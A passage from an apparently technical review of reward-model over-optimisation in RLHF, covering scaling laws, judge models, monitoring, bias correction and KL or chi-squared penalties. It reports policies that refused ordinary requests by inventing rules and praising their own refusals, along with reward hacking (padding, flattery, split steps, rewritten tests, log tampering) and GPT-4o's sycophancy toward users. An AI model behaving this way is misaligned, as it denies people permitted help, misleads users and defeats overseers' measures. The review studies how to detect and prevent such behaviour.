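| 0.6 billion, noisy labels | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy labels | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 |
| 4 billion, exact labels | 0.972 | – | 0.721 |

The team also replaced best-of-N with a weighting of the samples that approximates reinforcement learning under a KL penalty. Across all the tests, the R² for √(log M) was between 0.95 and 0.99. √M clearly fitted worse, but log M fitted the smallest proxy about as well as √(log M) did. Statistical tests favoured √(log M) for the two larger proxies with exact labels. It is safe to conclude that returns diminish roughly logarithmically, but the exact power of log M is less certain.

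These tests cover the height of the peak but don't directly test its location, which is more useful for a developer to know. In the theory, increasing K stops helping at about log(pM), so the KL budget should grow in line with log(pM). For best-of-N, the divergence is about log N - 1, so N should grow in proportion to M.

If p were 1 percent, 300,000 comparisons would support a divergence of about 8, or roughly 8,000 samples. If p were 0.1 percent, they would support about 800 samples. Nobody can measure p directly, so the rule is better for adjusting a known limit than for setting one. A developer can use independent labels to find the best N at one dataset size and, when the dataset doubles, start new tests at twice that N.

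The theoretical limit levels off but never falls, so it shows only where further optimisation stops helping. The formulas of Gao and colleagues also describe the harm an imperfect proxy can do beyond that point. The theory also assumes a normal distribution, which is a simplification because the gold rewards in the experiment were skewed. The team didn't test human preferences or train a policy.

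### Scaling results for generative judges

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters that compare two short stories. Some reasoned before giving a verdict and others gave it immediately. The policies had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and trained with online DPO, in which the judge labels fresh pairs of the policy's own stories. The gold model was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on votes for stories on Reddit. Its preferences were expressed as Elo ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one of being preferred.

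Making the judge larger helped even when it was already larger than the policy. Among judges that answered immediately, each doubling of the judge's size was associated with about 136 more Elo points, and each doubling of the policy's size with about 176. These figures come from a fit to only 16 runs.

A judge's accuracy on a fixed test poorly predicted the quality of the policy it trained. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but the immediate judges trained the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons, measured by peak gold rating. One reasoning judge also trained a stronger policy when it was 79.2 percent accurate than after further training had raised its accuracy to 82.3 percent.

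One run with a reasoning judge shows over-optimisation clearly. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's proxy rating rose from 1,808 to 1,972 while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502. The gold ratings imply that the earlier policy would win about 85 percent of comparisons with the later one. Raychev and colleagues didn't fit a law in terms of KL divergence because their KL records weren't reliable enough.

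Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, seem at first to have found the opposite. They trained judges with up to 14 billion parameters to imitate gpt-oss-120b, which served as the gold judge, and used them in GRPO. With judges that scored without reasoning first, the gold reward eventually fell in every run, though larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak. With reasoning judges, the gold reward was still rising late in training.

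The difference probably comes from how the judges learned to reason. Liu, Yu and colleagues first trained theirs on the gold judge's written reasoning. When they skipped that step and used only reinforcement learning, as Raychev and colleagues did, the gold reward fell again. Agreement with the gold judge doesn't explain the difference, because an immediate judge that received scoring criteria from the gold judge agreed with it slightly more than the best reasoning judge did (89.7 against 89.3, where 100 is perfect), yet policies trained against it still over-optimised.

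A stronger judge can also delay the peak in the reference score past the end of training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the policy trained with the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, reached its highest reference score at step 200, while the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving at the last checkpoint. This is evidence that the peak comes later, but it doesn't show that the score would never peak.

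### What simulated gold models leave untested

These experiments measure how far a proxy departs from a gold model, but they can't measure how far the gold model departs from what people want. In an example from Gao and colleagues, the question was what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of ten answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 30,000 was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55, so by the experiment's measure the extra samples had improved the answer.

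The gold model may also share the proxy's preferences. Raychev and colleagues used judges from a single model family, and their gold judge gave its verdicts immediately, as did the judges that trained the best policies. A different judge from the same family preferred those policies' stories in only 42 of 80 comparisons. In one setting, 94 percent of the stories from the highest-rated policy had the same opening line, which a judge comparing two stories at a time can easily miss.

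Gao and colleagues expected their policies to be too weak to manipulate a reward model, and warned that their formulas might fail for policies that could do so. Liu and colleagues found such manipulation in an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with one of their reasoning judges. The policy refused ordinary requests, invented a rule that forbade them, and added a note praising its own refusal. The gold judge gave these answers high scores, even after the team added instructions against this to its prompt.

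The trick also worked on another judge, GPT-4.1, which preferred this policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90 percent of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. The gold reward never peaked in that run, so a developer using it to decide when to stop would have kept training.

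## Recognising exploitation of the reward and repairing the model

When a policy exploits its reward model, training can look successful because the answers are still fluent and the reward keeps rising. The usual sign of exploitation is a habit that spreads across answers to unrelated prompts. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) give the example of a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy learned to keep apologising because this increased its reward, until training collapsed.

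### Common forms of reward hacking

Huang and colleagues also list length, markdown formatting, emojis and particular phrases as patterns that policies exploit. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, sort such behaviour by what the policy takes advantage of:

| What the policy exploits | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|
| Surface features that the scorer likes | Padding, flattery, excessive politeness, fixed formats |
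| Work that the scorer doesn't check | Invented reasoning behind a correct answer, memorised solution patterns |
| Weaknesses of a particular judge | Hidden errors, text that manipulates the judge |
| Tools and tests around the task | Rewritten tests, tampering with logs |

Reward exploitation most commonly targets surface features. According to the survey, the exploitation in all four rows happens because a reward model compresses many qualities, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, into one number. A valid proof and an invented argument can then get the same score, and training favours whichever is easier to produce.

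The survey also presents the rows as stages that policies reach as they become more capable, but a policy doesn't have to be very large to manipulate a judge. The policy in the previous section that refused ordinary requests and praised its own refusals had 8 billion parameters.

### Flattery and goblins in ChatGPT

The best-known case of flattery is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released to ChatGPT users on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday and began restoring the previous version the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

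The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI doesn't report an experiment that removes the changes one at a time.

Before the launch, the model did well on fixed evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial probably helped so little because its measures included thumbs ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward used, and if people reward flattery in training, they are likely to reward it in a trial too.

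OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) examines why the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, which works out at about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

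To find the cause, OpenAI compared answers to the same training task with and without the creature words. The reward for the Nerdy personality scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets. OpenAI had applied this reward only to the Nerdy personality, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality. One likely way the words spread was through the reuse of model outputs as examples for supervised training, since OpenAI found many creature words in the data for GPT-5.5.

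OpenAI doesn't explain how it built the Nerdy reward, so we can learn little from the case about any particular kind of reward model. But it does show that a harmless-looking habit is hard to catch, because a single goblin in one answer is charming and no benchmark score fell.

### Rewards on individual reasoning steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so the policy gets more feedback than it would from a single score at the end. But the policy also controls how its solution is divided into steps, and it can exploit that control.

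*ScalePRM* (2025) reports reward hacks in both directions. In one setup, the share of correct steps made up 40 percent of the reward, and the policy split simple operations into many tiny steps. Suppose two of a solution's three steps are correct, a share of 0.67. Splitting each correct step into five raises the share to 10 out of 11, or 0.91. The total reward rises by about 0.10, although the solution is no better.

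In another setup, the reward for each step was divided by the number of steps. Each step of a correct four-step solution then earned 0.25, while a correct solution written as one step earned 1.0. The policy responded by writing each solution as a single step.

Adding up the step scores causes a different problem. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a policy that wrote more and more thinking steps because they scored well, and avoided solution steps because it could make mistakes in them. Other versions of the reward led the policy to write one enormous step or irrelevant replies such as "Happy Birthday." In a run with doubled step rewards, reward and accuracy fell sharply at training step 365.

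The paper's remedy is to use the lowest step score instead of the sum, so that adding steps can't raise the reward. If three steps score 0.6, 0.6 and -0.5, two more thinking steps at 0.6 raise the sum from 0.7 to 1.9 but leave the minimum at -0.5. Leaving out the bad step would still raise the minimum to 0.6, so the developer also needs to check that the solution reaches a correct answer.

Generative judges have similar weaknesses. In *ScalePRM*, some policies added unrelated material, which the judge evaluated instead of the actual solution. The judge gave perfect scores while accuracy on the test problems fell almost to zero. This happened when the software had no rules for the answer's format, such as a rule allowing only one final answer with nothing after it.

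A judge can also hack its own reward during training. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a judge that earned reward for making the same criticisms as people. The first version of the reward measured recall, the share of human criticisms that the judge also made, so the judge learned to write far too many criticisms. If people make four criticisms and the judge writes 20 that include all four, its recall is perfect.

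The team then tried F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of the judge's criticisms that people also made). In the example, precision is 0.2 and F1 is only 0.33. But after long training, the judge began to repeat identical criticisms, and the comparison gave it credit for them. To fix this, the team made the comparison check for repeated arguments first.

Reward hacking was also why the DeepSeek-R1 team avoided neural reward models in reasoning training. Programs that check answers have gaps too. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) gives the example of incomplete test cases, which let wrong code pass.

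### Monitoring a training run

Before training starts, a developer can set aside a few hundred prompts and save the reference policy's answers to them. At regular checkpoints, the current policy then answers the same prompts, and the developer compares the two sets in several ways:

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Judge from another model family | Quality that stalls while the reward rises | Faults that both judges overlook |
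| Human spot checks | Habits that nobody thought to measure | Rare habits, false reasoning that looks sound, flattery that readers enjoy |
| Length and repetition | Padding, repeated arguments, split steps | Flattery, overconfidence, errors in answers of normal length |
| KL divergence | Unusually fast or large changes in the policy | Whether the changes are good or bad |

The judge should be a different model from the reward and also independent of it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, warn that a judge with the same instructions as the reward tends to repeat the reward's mistakes. A second model from the same developer may not be enough either. The policy that praised its own refusals scored well with both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, which are both OpenAI models.

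People can notice things that no metric covers, as the testers of GPT-4o did, but they can read only a small sample. If a habit appears in 1 percent of answers, someone who reads 100 answers has more than a one-in-three chance of missing it. Readers also can't rely on the policy's written reasoning. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* distinguishes hacks that are visible in the reasoning from those hidden behind a plausible but false account.

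Length and repetition are very easy to measure. The answers of the judge that repeated its criticisms became much longer, and its reward for matching human criticisms rose while its reward for correct verdicts fell. A developer who logged only the total reward could have missed this, so each part is worth logging separately.

Longer answers aren't always padding. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) audits a policy trained with a reward that included a bonus for writing at least three lines of reasoning. Its answers to 1,319 school mathematics problems averaged 6.13 lines. Correct answers were longer than wrong ones (6.47 against 5.51 lines), and a larger share of their lines contained arithmetic (63 against 51 percent). This is evidence against simple padding with empty lines, but it doesn't rule out subtler hacks. Comparing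 answers to the same problems before and after training would be a more direct test.

KL divergence is the hardest of the four to interpret. Lamparth and colleagues describe a run in which the divergence gave no sign of a collapse while the policy's factual accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. Huang and colleagues, however, report a policy that moved further from its reference than a comparable policy did and gave better answers. The divergence is therefore more useful for deciding when to inspect a policy closely than for deciding whether something is wrong with it.

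Once a habit is visible, the developer can edit the answers to test whether the reward model is causing it. If deleting the apologies from a few hundred answers lowers their scores, the reward model is rewarding apologies. Pan and colleagues note that minor rewording can change scores substantially, because even a small edit usually produces a text that was not in the reward model's training data. The developer should therefore also make some neutral edits of the same size for comparison.

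It's harder to tell why the policy has the habit. OpenAI discusses an experiment in which researchers train a model to believe that its grader prefers one style of code. If the model then writes in that style, it may be seeking reward, but it may instead assume that the user wants that style too, or the training may just have brought the style to mind. OpenAI therefore gives the grader and another party, such as the user, opposing preferences and checks whose preference the model follows.

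### Correcting a known bias

If the reward adds up several signals and only one is at fault, the developer can drop that signal, as OpenAI did with the Nerdy reward. A bias inside a single reward model is harder to remove. The usual approach is to measure how strongly the score depends on the unwanted feature and subtract that part. For length, a simple version is

$$r_{\text{new}} = r - \lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

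With λ = 8, an answer loses 4 points for every 50 extra tokens.

Lamparth and colleagues tested this penalty in GRPO. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps with a fixed 8-billion-parameter reward model and groups of four answers. They used four random seeds for each value of λ. They then measured several qualities that the penalty wasn't meant to change. Confidence is the probability the policy states for its own answer, and TriviaQA is a test of factual questions with free-form answers.

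| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU, multiple choice (percent correct) | 60 | 61 | 61 | 62 |
| TriviaQA (percent correct) | 56 | 56 | 52 | 41 |
| Average stated confidence (percent) | 81 | 80 | 82 | 84 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, and multiple-choice accuracy didn't fall. But the policy became more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA. Its confidence also became less reliable for predicting which answers were right. None of this happened with λ = 0, so the penalty caused it.

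Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, where removing one bias shifts the optimisation to another. They suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models tend to favour the more confident answers that result. Their results only partly support this explanation. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, but 15 of those 19 points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. The experiment also doesn't show that the extra confidence made the answers less accurate. The size of the drop in accuracy is uncertain too, since the 95 percent interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29 to 52 percent.

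A small model shows how substitution can happen. Suppose length, confidence and quality each vary normally across the reference policy's answers, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The proxy reward is a × length + b × confidence + w × quality, while the gold reward is only w × quality. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each answer's probability by the exponential of its proxy reward divided by β. This raises the average of each feature according to its own weight and the weights of the features it correlates with. If confidence and quality are uncorrelated, removing the length term changes the averages by

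$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho_{LC}\,a}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{gold}} = -\frac{\rho_{LQ}\,a\,w}{\beta}$$

where ρ_LC is the correlation of length with confidence and ρ_LQ its correlation with quality. Suppose longer answers are less confident (ρ_LC = -0.5) but slightly better (ρ_LQ = 0.3), and a, w and β are all 1. Removing the length bias then raises average confidence by 0.5 and lowers the gold reward by 0.3.

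A benchmark with a fixed set of answers wouldn't show this. On those answers, the reward no longer depends on length, and its weight on confidence is still b, so the correction looks clean. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the problem is general. They construct four reference policies for which every such benchmark gives the same result, even if it includes the gold reward of each test answer. Yet the same correction has a different outcome for each policy:

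| Gold reward | No other bias changes | Another bias changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

To tell these outcomes apart, a developer has to train a model or select answers with both the original and the corrected reward, then compare the resulting answers. The comparison should cover quality and other features, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy. It can rule out substitution only for the features it covers. The team surveyed 30 published correction methods, and none came with all of this evidence.

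The benchmark figure can also mislead. The team re-tested a published method that fits a smooth curve to the relation between length and score and subtracts it. Across five reward models, the method cut the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 on chat prompts. But that correlation pools answers to different prompts, while best-of-N and GRPO compare answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, four of the five models ended up favouring shorter answers, and in three of those this bias was stronger than the original bias towards longer ones.

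When a correction lowers quality, the developer can try subtracting only part of the bias. If some partial correction beats the original reward, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the feature probably carried real information about quality, and the developer needs a different repair.

### Updating the reward model with the policy's internal states

Corrections like these require someone to have found the bias first. Huang and colleagues instead try to keep the reward model up to date as the policy changes. Their method, R2M (Real-Time Aligned Reward Model), gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states.

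The idea came from comparing the policy's hidden states for hacked and normal answers. For each of 100 prompts, the team sorted the policy's answers by hand into eight hacked and eight normal ones. The average similarity between hidden states was 0.67 among hacked answers, 0.75 among normal ones, and 0.45 between the two groups. The states therefore seem to contain information about whether an answer is a hack, but the team didn't test whether they could be used to detect a new kind of hack.

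R2M changes the last stage of an ordinary single-response scorer. An attention layer uses the scorer's state at the last token to pick out relevant information from the policy's hidden states, which gives a second state. The scoring head then receives a weighted mixture of the two:

$$h = \omega\, h_{\text{scorer}} + (1-\omega)\, h_{\text{policy}}, \qquad \omega = \max\!\left(\frac{1+\cos(\pi t/T)}{2},\ \Omega\right)$$

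Here t is the current training step, T is the total number of steps, and Ω is the minimum weight of the scorer's own state. At the start of training, the mixture contains only the scorer's state. With Ω = 0.6, it reaches 60 percent scorer and 40 percent policy after about 44 percent of the run and then stays there.

After each policy update, R2M pairs the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers in each group and trains the attention layer and scoring head on these preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. The rest of the reward model doesn't change, so the update adds little computation. A second loss term is lower when one answer's score stands out from the others in its group. This term standardises the scores first, so the model can't reduce it just by scaling up all the gaps between scores.

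The table gives results with GRPO. The chat policy has 8 billion parameters, and the policy that summarises Reddit posts has 2.8 billion. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 is adjusted for length.

| Reward model | Chat win rate | Average chat length | Summary win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised start only) | 22.9 | 1,899 | 42.3 |
| Fixed | 29.5 | 2,216 | 75.2 |
| Fixed, after more preference training | 31.5 | 2,278 | 66.3 |
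| Only the scoring head updated | 32.0 | 2,250 | 67.0 |
| R2M without updates | 25.6 | 2,261 | 51.1 |
| R2M | 35.6 | 2,011 | 81.0 |

R2M had the highest win rates, and its chat answers lengthened much less during training than those of the policy with a fixed reward model. Its reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences rose from 72.3 to 78.6 percent. The hidden states matter, since replacing them with random noise in a similar chat experiment lowered the win rate from 34.5 to 25.4 percent.

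But R2M's preference pairs come from the reward model's own scores, with no new human judgements. If the reward model favours apologies, the most apologetic answer in a group may become the preferred one, and the update would strengthen the mistake. In the summary results, updating only the scoring head gave a win rate 8 points lower than leaving the reward model alone, so updates of this kind can do harm. R2M avoided that loss, but Huang and colleagues don't test whether it can correct a preference that was wrong from the start.

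### Relabelling fresh answers and retraining

New judgements can correct a mistaken preference in the reward model. The developer samples answers from the current policy, has people or a trusted judge compare them, retrains the reward model with the new comparisons, and continues training the policy. The reward model then learns from the kind of answers it has to score, including any that exploit its mistakes.

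For this to work, the groups must contain some answers that don't use the hack. If all four candidates apologise, ranking them can't teach the reward model that apologies are unnecessary. A developer can add answers from the reference policy or an earlier checkpoint to each group. A multi-response scorer needs new labels for these mixed groups as a whole.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining with a simulated gold reward. Over-optimisation decreased over successive rounds as the reward model came closer to the gold reward, but the improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained.

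The formula of Gao and colleagues predicts diminishing returns, since the extra gain grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The second round adds 0.69 units, the third adds 0.41, and the fourth adds 0.29. The formula also implies that retraining leaves some errors in place, such as scores that are high by chance, which selection always picks out.

In the formula, each round continues from the previous round's policy. In the 2025 experiments, however, the most reliable method was to restart every round from the original policy and train it against the newest reward model. This limits how far the policy can improve, but it discards any behaviour learned in earlier rounds.

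Starting again helps only if the training data are also clean. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it used creature words such as "goblin" even more than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI has since filtered such words out of its training data, but for GPT-5.5 it had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress them.

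## Limiting the policy with KL penalties and pessimistic objectives

Repairing a reward model requires either a known bias to correct or new judgements. A developer can also leave the reward model unchanged and limit how far the policy optimises its scores. The usual method is a KL penalty on moving away from the reference policy. Pessimistic objectives instead account for the possibility that a score may be too high when little evidence supports it.

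### How the KL penalty trades reward against probability

With β as the weight of the penalty, the objective from Liu, Shi and Sun is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by the exponential of its reward divided by β. Dividing by the sum Z(x) then makes the probabilities add up to 1:

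$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

To see why, put this formula into the objective, which then becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Only the second term depends on the policy, and it is zero only when π equals π*.

Suppose the reference policy gives an ordinary answer 99.9 percent of the time, with proxy and gold rewards both equal to 1. The other 0.1 percent of the time, it gives a worthless answer that the reward model overrates, with a proxy reward of 3 and a gold reward of 0.

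| β | Share of the overrated answer | Average proxy reward | Average gold reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 5.2% | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | 12.9% | 1.26 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| 0.3 | 44.0% | 1.88 | 0.56 | 2.36 |
| 0.2 | 95.7% | 2.91 | 0.04 | 6.43 |

The probability of the overrated answer rises quite suddenly as β falls. It becomes the more likely of the two answers when β drops below the reward gap divided by the logarithm of the reference odds, which here is 2 / log 999, or 0.29. Making the answer ten times rarer would lower that threshold only to 0.22, so rarity is weak protection against a large scoring error.

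### Is the penalty more than early stopping?

Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty in PPO, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence from the initial policy, but the gold reward at any given divergence was the same as without one. The proxy reward was higher, so the penalty widened the gap between the two. In effect, the penalty worked like early stopping, and the team left it out of all its other experiments. They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

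Later results suggest the penalty can do more. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on general instructions and stopped every run early. The policy won 52.8 percent of comparisons with reference answers when trained with a KL penalty and 44.2 percent when trained without one. They don't compare the runs at equal divergence, so this doesn't directly contradict the older result.

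The penalty can also hurt performance when the reward is accurate. On school mathematics problems with a program checking the answers, the penalty lowered a 0.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy from 52.1 to 44.2 percent. Ackermann and colleagues note that the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it for stability.

### When scoring errors have heavy tails

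A KL limit works badly if extreme scoring errors are fairly common. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reference policy's rewards have a heavy-tailed distribution, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

Their construction makes very high scores slightly more frequent. Suppose the proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³. Raising the probability of scores above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1 percent adds about 15 to the average reward and gives a KL divergence of 0.15. Raising the probability of scores above a million to one in 100,000 also adds about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003. Nearly all the answers are the same as before, so if the high scores are errors, the gold reward hardly changes.

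With a lighter tail, the same trick requires a larger divergence. If the probability of exceeding t were e⁻ᵗ, adding 15 in this way would require a divergence of about 15 at either threshold. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the gold reward, and the gold reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the average gold reward without limit.

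The theorem for heavy tails shows that bad policies with a low divergence exist, but does not show that training will find them. To test how exploitable a real reward model is, the team searched for token sequences that Starling 7B scored highly. A policy that used the best one 1 percent of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. That gain is small for such a large divergence, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

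Capping the scores removes the extreme gains, but it also removes real differences above the cap. The LessWrong post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* mentions another option, which is to cap how many times more probable any answer can become than it was under the reference policy. If that cap is C, the average size of the error under the new policy is at most C times the average under the reference policy, however heavy the tails of the error distribution are. Best-of-N has such a cap because it can't make any answer more than N times as likely.

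### Replacing KL with chi-squared

The chi-squared divergence uses the average of this probability ratio instead of its maximum:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] - 1$$

The chi-squared divergence penalizes large increases in probability much more than KL does. In the two-answer example, raising the overrated answer's share from 5.2 to 95.7 percent multiplies the KL divergence by about 40 and the chi-squared divergence by about 350.

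Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this divergence to guarantee a minimum gain in gold reward. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and gold reward on the reference policy's answers, and measure each reward's gain in its own standard deviations. Then

$$\text{gold gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The proof splits the standardised proxy reward into ρ times the gold reward and a remainder. On the reference policy's answers, the remainder has a mean of zero and a variance of 1 - ρ². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, moving to the new policy can raise the remainder's average by at most the square root in the formula. The rest of the proxy gain must come from the gold reward.

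With a correlation of 0.8 between the proxy and gold rewards, a proxy gain of 1.5 standard deviations and a chi-squared divergence of 4, the gold reward rises by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If the same proxy gain takes a divergence of 9, the lower bound is negative, so improvement is no longer guaranteed. The formula also suggests a penalty equal to √χ² times the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 - ρ²).

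In the team's chatbot experiment, a larger reward model supplied the gold reward. The reference policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. With the best setting for each penalty, the median over five runs was 16.94 for chi-squared and 16.81 for KL. That gap is smaller than the standard deviation across the KL runs (0.27), so the better argument for chi-squared is that it worked over a wider range of penalty weights.

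### Assuming the worst plausible reward model

Zhu and colleagues, whose analysis of full rankings came up earlier, apply pessimism to the reward model's own parameters. As in that analysis, the reward is a weighted sum of known features, here with estimated weights θ̂. The comparisons also determine an ellipsoid of plausible weights around that estimate. The policy maximises its reward under the least favourable weights in the ellipsoid:

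$$\max_\pi \min_{\theta} \theta^\top z_\pi = \max_\pi \left(\hat\theta^\top z_\pi - c\,\sqrt{z_\pi^\top \Sigma^{-1} z_\pi}\right)$$

Here z_π is the average feature vector of the policy's answers, measured from a fixed baseline. The matrix Σ measures how much information the comparisons provide about each combination of features, and c sets the size of the ellipsoid. For example, an answer with an estimated advantage of 1.5 and a margin of error of 1.0 scores 0.5 after the margin is subtracted, so it ranks below an answer with an estimate of 1.0 and a margin of 0.2, which scores 0.8.

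If the true weights lie in the ellipsoid, the pessimistic value never exceeds the true one. The chosen policy therefore falls short of any other policy by at most twice that policy's margin of error. The margin shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons, provided they cover the features of good answers. Zhu and colleagues also construct a four-answer case where optimising the plain estimate leaves a gap that more data doesn't remove, while the pessimistic rule closes it. But in practice, a neural reward model learns its features as well as its weights, so the ellipsoid can miss much of the uncertainty.

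### Selecting an answer less greedily

The same ideas work without training the policy. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) replaces best-of-N's fixed choice with a random one, in which candidate i wins with probability

$$\frac{e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{r_j/\beta}}$$

With a very small β, this rule is ordinary best-of-N, and with a very large β it picks a candidate at random. For rewards between 0 and 1, the KL divergence from the ideal KL-penalised policy to this rule is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/N. With 64 samples, this bound is 0.02 at β = 0.5, but 86 at β = 0.1, which is too loose to be useful. Because the rule approximates the KL-penalised policy, it also tends to favour overrated answers.

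Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, propose a selection rule based on chi-squared. It gives each answer the weight

$$w(y) = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

and chooses λ so that the average weight over the samples is 1. It then goes through the samples and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, stopping at the first acceptance. The table shows the probabilities the two rules aim for with four candidates.

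| Score | Soft, β = 1 | Chi-squared, β = 1 | Soft, β = 0.5 | Chi-squared, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 60% | 54% | 84% | 75% |
| 1.0 | 22% | 29% | 11% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 17% | 4% | 0% |
| -0.5 | 5% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

The rules differ much more with many samples. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the chi-squared rule can multiply an answer's probability by at most 11, while the KL solution can multiply it by up to 22,000.

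The guarantee depends on ε, the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's answers, and on coverage C, the average probability ratio between an ideal policy and the reference policy. If the reference policy is right 5 percent of the time, a policy that spreads its probability over the correct answers in the same proportions has C = 20. With a maximum reward of 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfalls from the ideal policy are

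$$\text{best-of-N: } \frac{C}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N} \qquad\qquad \text{chi-squared: } \varepsilon\sqrt{C} + \beta C + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}$$

Increasing N in best-of-N turns up better answers but also more errors. The chi-squared rule controls errors through β, so its guarantee holds however many samples are drawn. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the smallest shortfall it can guarantee is about 0.03, compared with 0.1 for best-of-N. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a better rate.

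Their tests show a smaller advantage. They compared best-of-8,192 with the chi-squared rule at its best β, using Phi-3-Mini as the policy, three sets of questions and four reward models. The chi-squared rule did better in eight of the twelve combinations, though many of the differences were within the margin of error. With the weakest reward model on school mathematics, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6 percent relative to the reference policy, while the chi-squared rule raised it by 0.9 percent. The comparison somewhat favours the chi-squared rule, because the team tuned β but not N.

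### Does pessimism give up real improvements?

Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue in *From Curiosity to Caution* that the chi-squared rule, which Block helped to develop, is too conservative because it penalises every unusual answer, including those that are unusual because they are better. They think a penalty should depend on whether the reward model is likely to be wrong about the particular answer.

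To estimate this, they train a small network to predict the reward model's hidden state on ordinary answers from the policy. Its prediction error tends to be larger on unfamiliar answers, so they subtract it from the score:

$$r_{\text{cautious}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\|P(x,y) - T(x,y)\|^2$$

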